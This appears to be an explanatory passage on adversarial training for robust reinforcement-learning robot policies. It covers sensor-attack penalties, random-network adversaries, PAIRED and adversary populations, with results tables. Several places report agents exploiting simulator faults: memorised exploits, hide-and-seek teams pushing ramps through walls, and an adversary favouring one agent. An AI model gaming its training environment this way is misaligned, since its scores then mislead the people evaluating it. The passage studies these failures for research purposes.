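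This problem is harder than the others, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it may have no best policy, because doing better in one state can mean doing worse in another. In their three-state example, false readings reduce the normally optimal policy's score to zero, while a policy that acts at random still scores above zero because it ignores its readings. A policy that replays a memorised exploit would be just as immune, so training against false readings could favour it over a policy that does the task as intended and relies on its readings to do so.

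The obvious training method, letting an attacker alter the readings while the agent learns, left the Hopper robot hardly able to hop even when it was not under attack. Without an attack, Hopper scored 3,168 after ordinary training, 174 after training with the attacker active on half of the steps, and 6 after training with the attacker active on all of them.

Zhang and colleagues therefore penalised sharp responses directly:

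objective = J − κ × Σ max over ŝ in B(s) of [ difference between π(s) and π(ŝ) ]

The spatial penalty in CAPS has almost the same form, but it compares each state with a random neighbour, and this one searches for the neighbour that changes the action most. The justification is a theorem that limits how much an adversary can lower the score:

largest loss ≤ 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × D

where R is the largest possible reward in one step and D is the largest change in the action probabilities that a false reading can cause. The guarantee is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is about 19,800 × R × D, but no policy can lose more than 200 × R in total, so the theorem gives useful information only if D is below about 1%.

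In experiments, the penalty worked much better than the theorem guarantees. A simulated humanoid's score under the strongest attack rose from 884 to 6,074, and its score without an attack rose from 5,271 to 6,624.

The 2021 paper went back to training with an adversary, this time one that learns. The agent and the adversary take turns learning, much as in the method of Pinto and colleagues. The adversary needs no access to the inside of the agent's network, because it can treat the agent as part of its environment.

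Memory helped here. In a small grid world, an adversary that could shift the agent's apparent position by one square made it run into the same trap again and again, though the agent had a perfect policy for the undisturbed grid. A policy that remembered its past readings and moves almost eliminated the problem. On the robots, memory alone didn't help, but memory together with adversarial training did. For each method Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents, attacked them all with hundreds of adversaries, and reported the agent with the median result:

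| Training | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, worst attack | Ant, no attack | Ant, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 7,117 | −660 | 5,687 | −872 |
| Penalty on sharp responses | 3,632 | 3,028 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Adversary and memory | 5,766 | 2,485 | 5,612 | 716 |
| Adversary, memory and penalty | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,359 | 3,765 |

The penalty alone halved the undisturbed score on HalfCheetah. If the lost half had come from exploiting a simulator fault, losing it would be a success. But the faster policy trained without the penalty may just have been running well, with quick reactions that an attacker could use against it.

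### The untrained adversary in DeXtreme

Handa and colleagues also used a random network adversary when they trained their robot hand to turn a block. This is a neural network with random weights that takes the simulation's state as input and outputs a meaningless action. The name is misleading, because the network is never trained and has no goal. The simulator mixes the network's action into the policy's own with the same formula that Tessler and colleagues use. The automatic procedure that widened the other noise ranges also set the formula's α, which started at zero and reached a maximum of 0.16.

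OpenAI introduced the method in its work on solving a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, and used a new network for every episode. To save memory, Handa and colleagues use one network for all the simulated hands. They switch off a different random part of it for each hand and change the pattern from time to time.

The random network is meant to imitate physics that the simulator leaves out. Its output depends on the robot's position and movement, as does the error from a badly modelled joint or contact, whereas ordinary noise is unrelated to what the robot is doing.

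This method's effect on a brittle exploit should fall somewhere between that of per-step noise and that of a constant offset. The error differs from state to state, so the agent can't know it on a first attempt. But until the pattern changes, the same state always produces the same error, so a policy with memory could miss once, return to the same state and correct its aim. The network also has no tendency to push in the harmful direction, so with many joints its typical effect should be much closer to that of random noise than to that of a trained adversary.

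Handa and colleagues didn't test the policy without the random network, so the network's contribution to the hand's success is unknown. It may have helped, because in the 2025 study of random forces on a humanoid, the method that coped best with unfamiliar joint stiffness also used disturbances that depended on the robot's state.

### Adversaries that are too strong

An adversary with enough force can always stop the robot from doing its task, which leaves the agent with nothing to learn from. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make training unstable well before that point. Tessler and colleagues found that their replacement method did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole on a cart, and they suggest that an adversary tuned on Hopper was too strong for such a delicate task. Giving the adversary more learning steps than the agent also lowered the scores, although in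 theory the order of learning shouldn't matter for this method.

Even when training goes well, preparing for the worst case can make a policy too cautious. Under random drift, the best policy for the robot beside a drop stayed about 11 centimetres from the edge and gave up 2.2 of its 10 points. If an engineer set an adversary's limit at 30 centimetres to cover nearly all of that drift, the best policy would stay 30 centimetres from the edge and give up 6 points.

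Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, use a gentler opponent. It chooses which simulator variant the agent practises in, within a range the engineer sets, and is rewarded when the agent behaves differently there than in the standard simulator. As the agent masters one kind of variant, its behaviour there returns to normal, and the opponent moves on to another.

One test of this method used a simulated spacecraft whose engine strength varied from 8 to 20. Every variant could be solved, since landing is impossible only below 7.5. Agents that practised with all strengths equally often failed when the engine was weak, whereas agents trained on strengths chosen by a learned policy did nearly as well as those trained on a hand-picked curriculum of difficult cases. However, the method can't remove a fault that every variant shares, such as an error in the contact code.

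### An adversary that seemed to favour one agent

Another way to discourage impossible tasks is to train two agents and reward the adversary for the gap between their scores. An impossible task gives both agents the same low score, so the adversary earns no reward for it. Dennis and colleagues introduced this method, called PAIRED, in 2020. One agent, the protagonist, is rewarded for closing the gap, while the other, the antagonist, is rewarded for widening it, as the adversary is.

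Dharna and colleagues report that training failed when Dennis's team tried PAIRED on a simulated robot. The adversary could change the resistance of a joint while the robot was moving. It appeared to tell the protagonist and antagonist agents apart, and it applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the performance gap between them without teaching the protagonist anything.

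The researchers never established how the adversary told the agents apart. Once the two moved differently, the adversary may have been able to distinguish them from the robot's position alone, and the antagonist could have learned to return to positions that identified it. An adversary that had to fix the resistance before the episode and apply the same resistance to both agents couldn't have favoured either. The methods of Pinto, Tessler and Zhang avoid this problem because their adversaries face only one agent and gain nothing by helping it.

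### Overfitting to one adversary

An agent can also learn its adversary's weaknesses instead of becoming robust. Suppose the adversary has learned to always turn the invented arm's wrist 0.005 radians to the left. The agent can aim 0.005 radians to the right and hit the faulty edge every time. If the adversary switches sides, the agent can learn to aim the other way. Pinto and colleagues keep training the adversary for this reason, but the two may keep adapting to each other without converging, and the final policy may be robust only to the last few adversaries it trained against.

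*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) found signs of this in the 2021 method of Zhang and colleagues. Agents trained against the original kind of attacker did only slightly better against it than agents trained against a stronger kind, and they did much worse against the stronger kind. The paper also notes that training the attacker can be the slowest part of the process.

The usual remedy is to train against several adversaries at once, so that no single correction works against all of them. If half turn the wrist left and half turn it right, the agent can't tell which way to aim and hits the edge at most half the time. A larger and more varied group lowers its chances further.

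Robustness also depends on how the training combines the adversaries. An earlier population method, RAP, averages over the whole group. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) argues that averaging can weaken the training because harmless adversaries dilute the harmful ones. To test this, the researchers froze each trained policy and trained new adversaries against it with ten random seeds. Their own population method, ROLAH, withstood these adversaries better than RAP. Training with a single adversary, as Pinto and colleagues do, protected fairly well against simple action noise but less well against the newly trained adversaries. One variant, ROLAH-all, surprised the researchers by doing badly even against the worst adversary in its own training group.

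### Could the adversary exploit the simulator too?

An adversary also learns by trial and error in a flawed simulator, and it is rewarded for exploiting any fault that lowers the agent's score. In the benchmark where PhysX ejected cans from baskets, an adversary allowed to nudge a can would need to learn little besides how to trigger the ejection. The agent would then train against a disturbance that can't happen in reality, and might learn to avoid baskets.

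OpenAI's hide-and-seek game shows that opponents do find such faults. When the hiders forced ramps through a wall, they gained only by hurting the seekers. Competition didn't stop either team from using faults that helped it win. However, the game had two teams with their own tasks, rather than a robot and an adversary with a small force limit.

The evidence from force adversaries is limited but more reassuring. Pinto and colleagues examined what their adversary had learned on two robots, and both tactics make sense in real physics. When the cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. On Hopper, it pushed sideways while the robot was in the air and pushed up on the foot while it was on the ground, which reduced the foot's grip.

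### Robustness tests and exploits

None of these experiments counted physics exploits before and after adversarial training. Pinto and colleagues changed masses and friction and trained new adversaries. Tessler and colleagues changed masses and replaced some commands with random ones, while Zhang and colleagues attacked the readings. The more recent *Taming the Adversary* (2026) uses the same type of test. Its method rates disturbances by how much they worsen performance relative to their size. It compares seven methods on a simulated double pendulum with the mass of each pole halved or doubled, and also applies forces slightly or well beyond the limits used in training.

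A policy can pass all these tests and still exploit the simulator. Changing a robot's mass doesn't fix the contact code, and a disturbance stops only the exploits that are sensitive to it. The fish's flutter would probably survive both random noise and an adversary that mixes small errors into the commands. The adversary might do best by opposing the flutter with its own movements, but a small α would make them too weak to have much effect.

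Scores measured without disturbances also can't show whether adversarial training removed an exploit. The training raised HalfCheetah's best score in Pinto and colleagues' experiment and lowered its score in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The drop could mean that an exploit had gone or that the robot had become too cautious, while the rise could come from better running or from an exploit that training had made more reliable.
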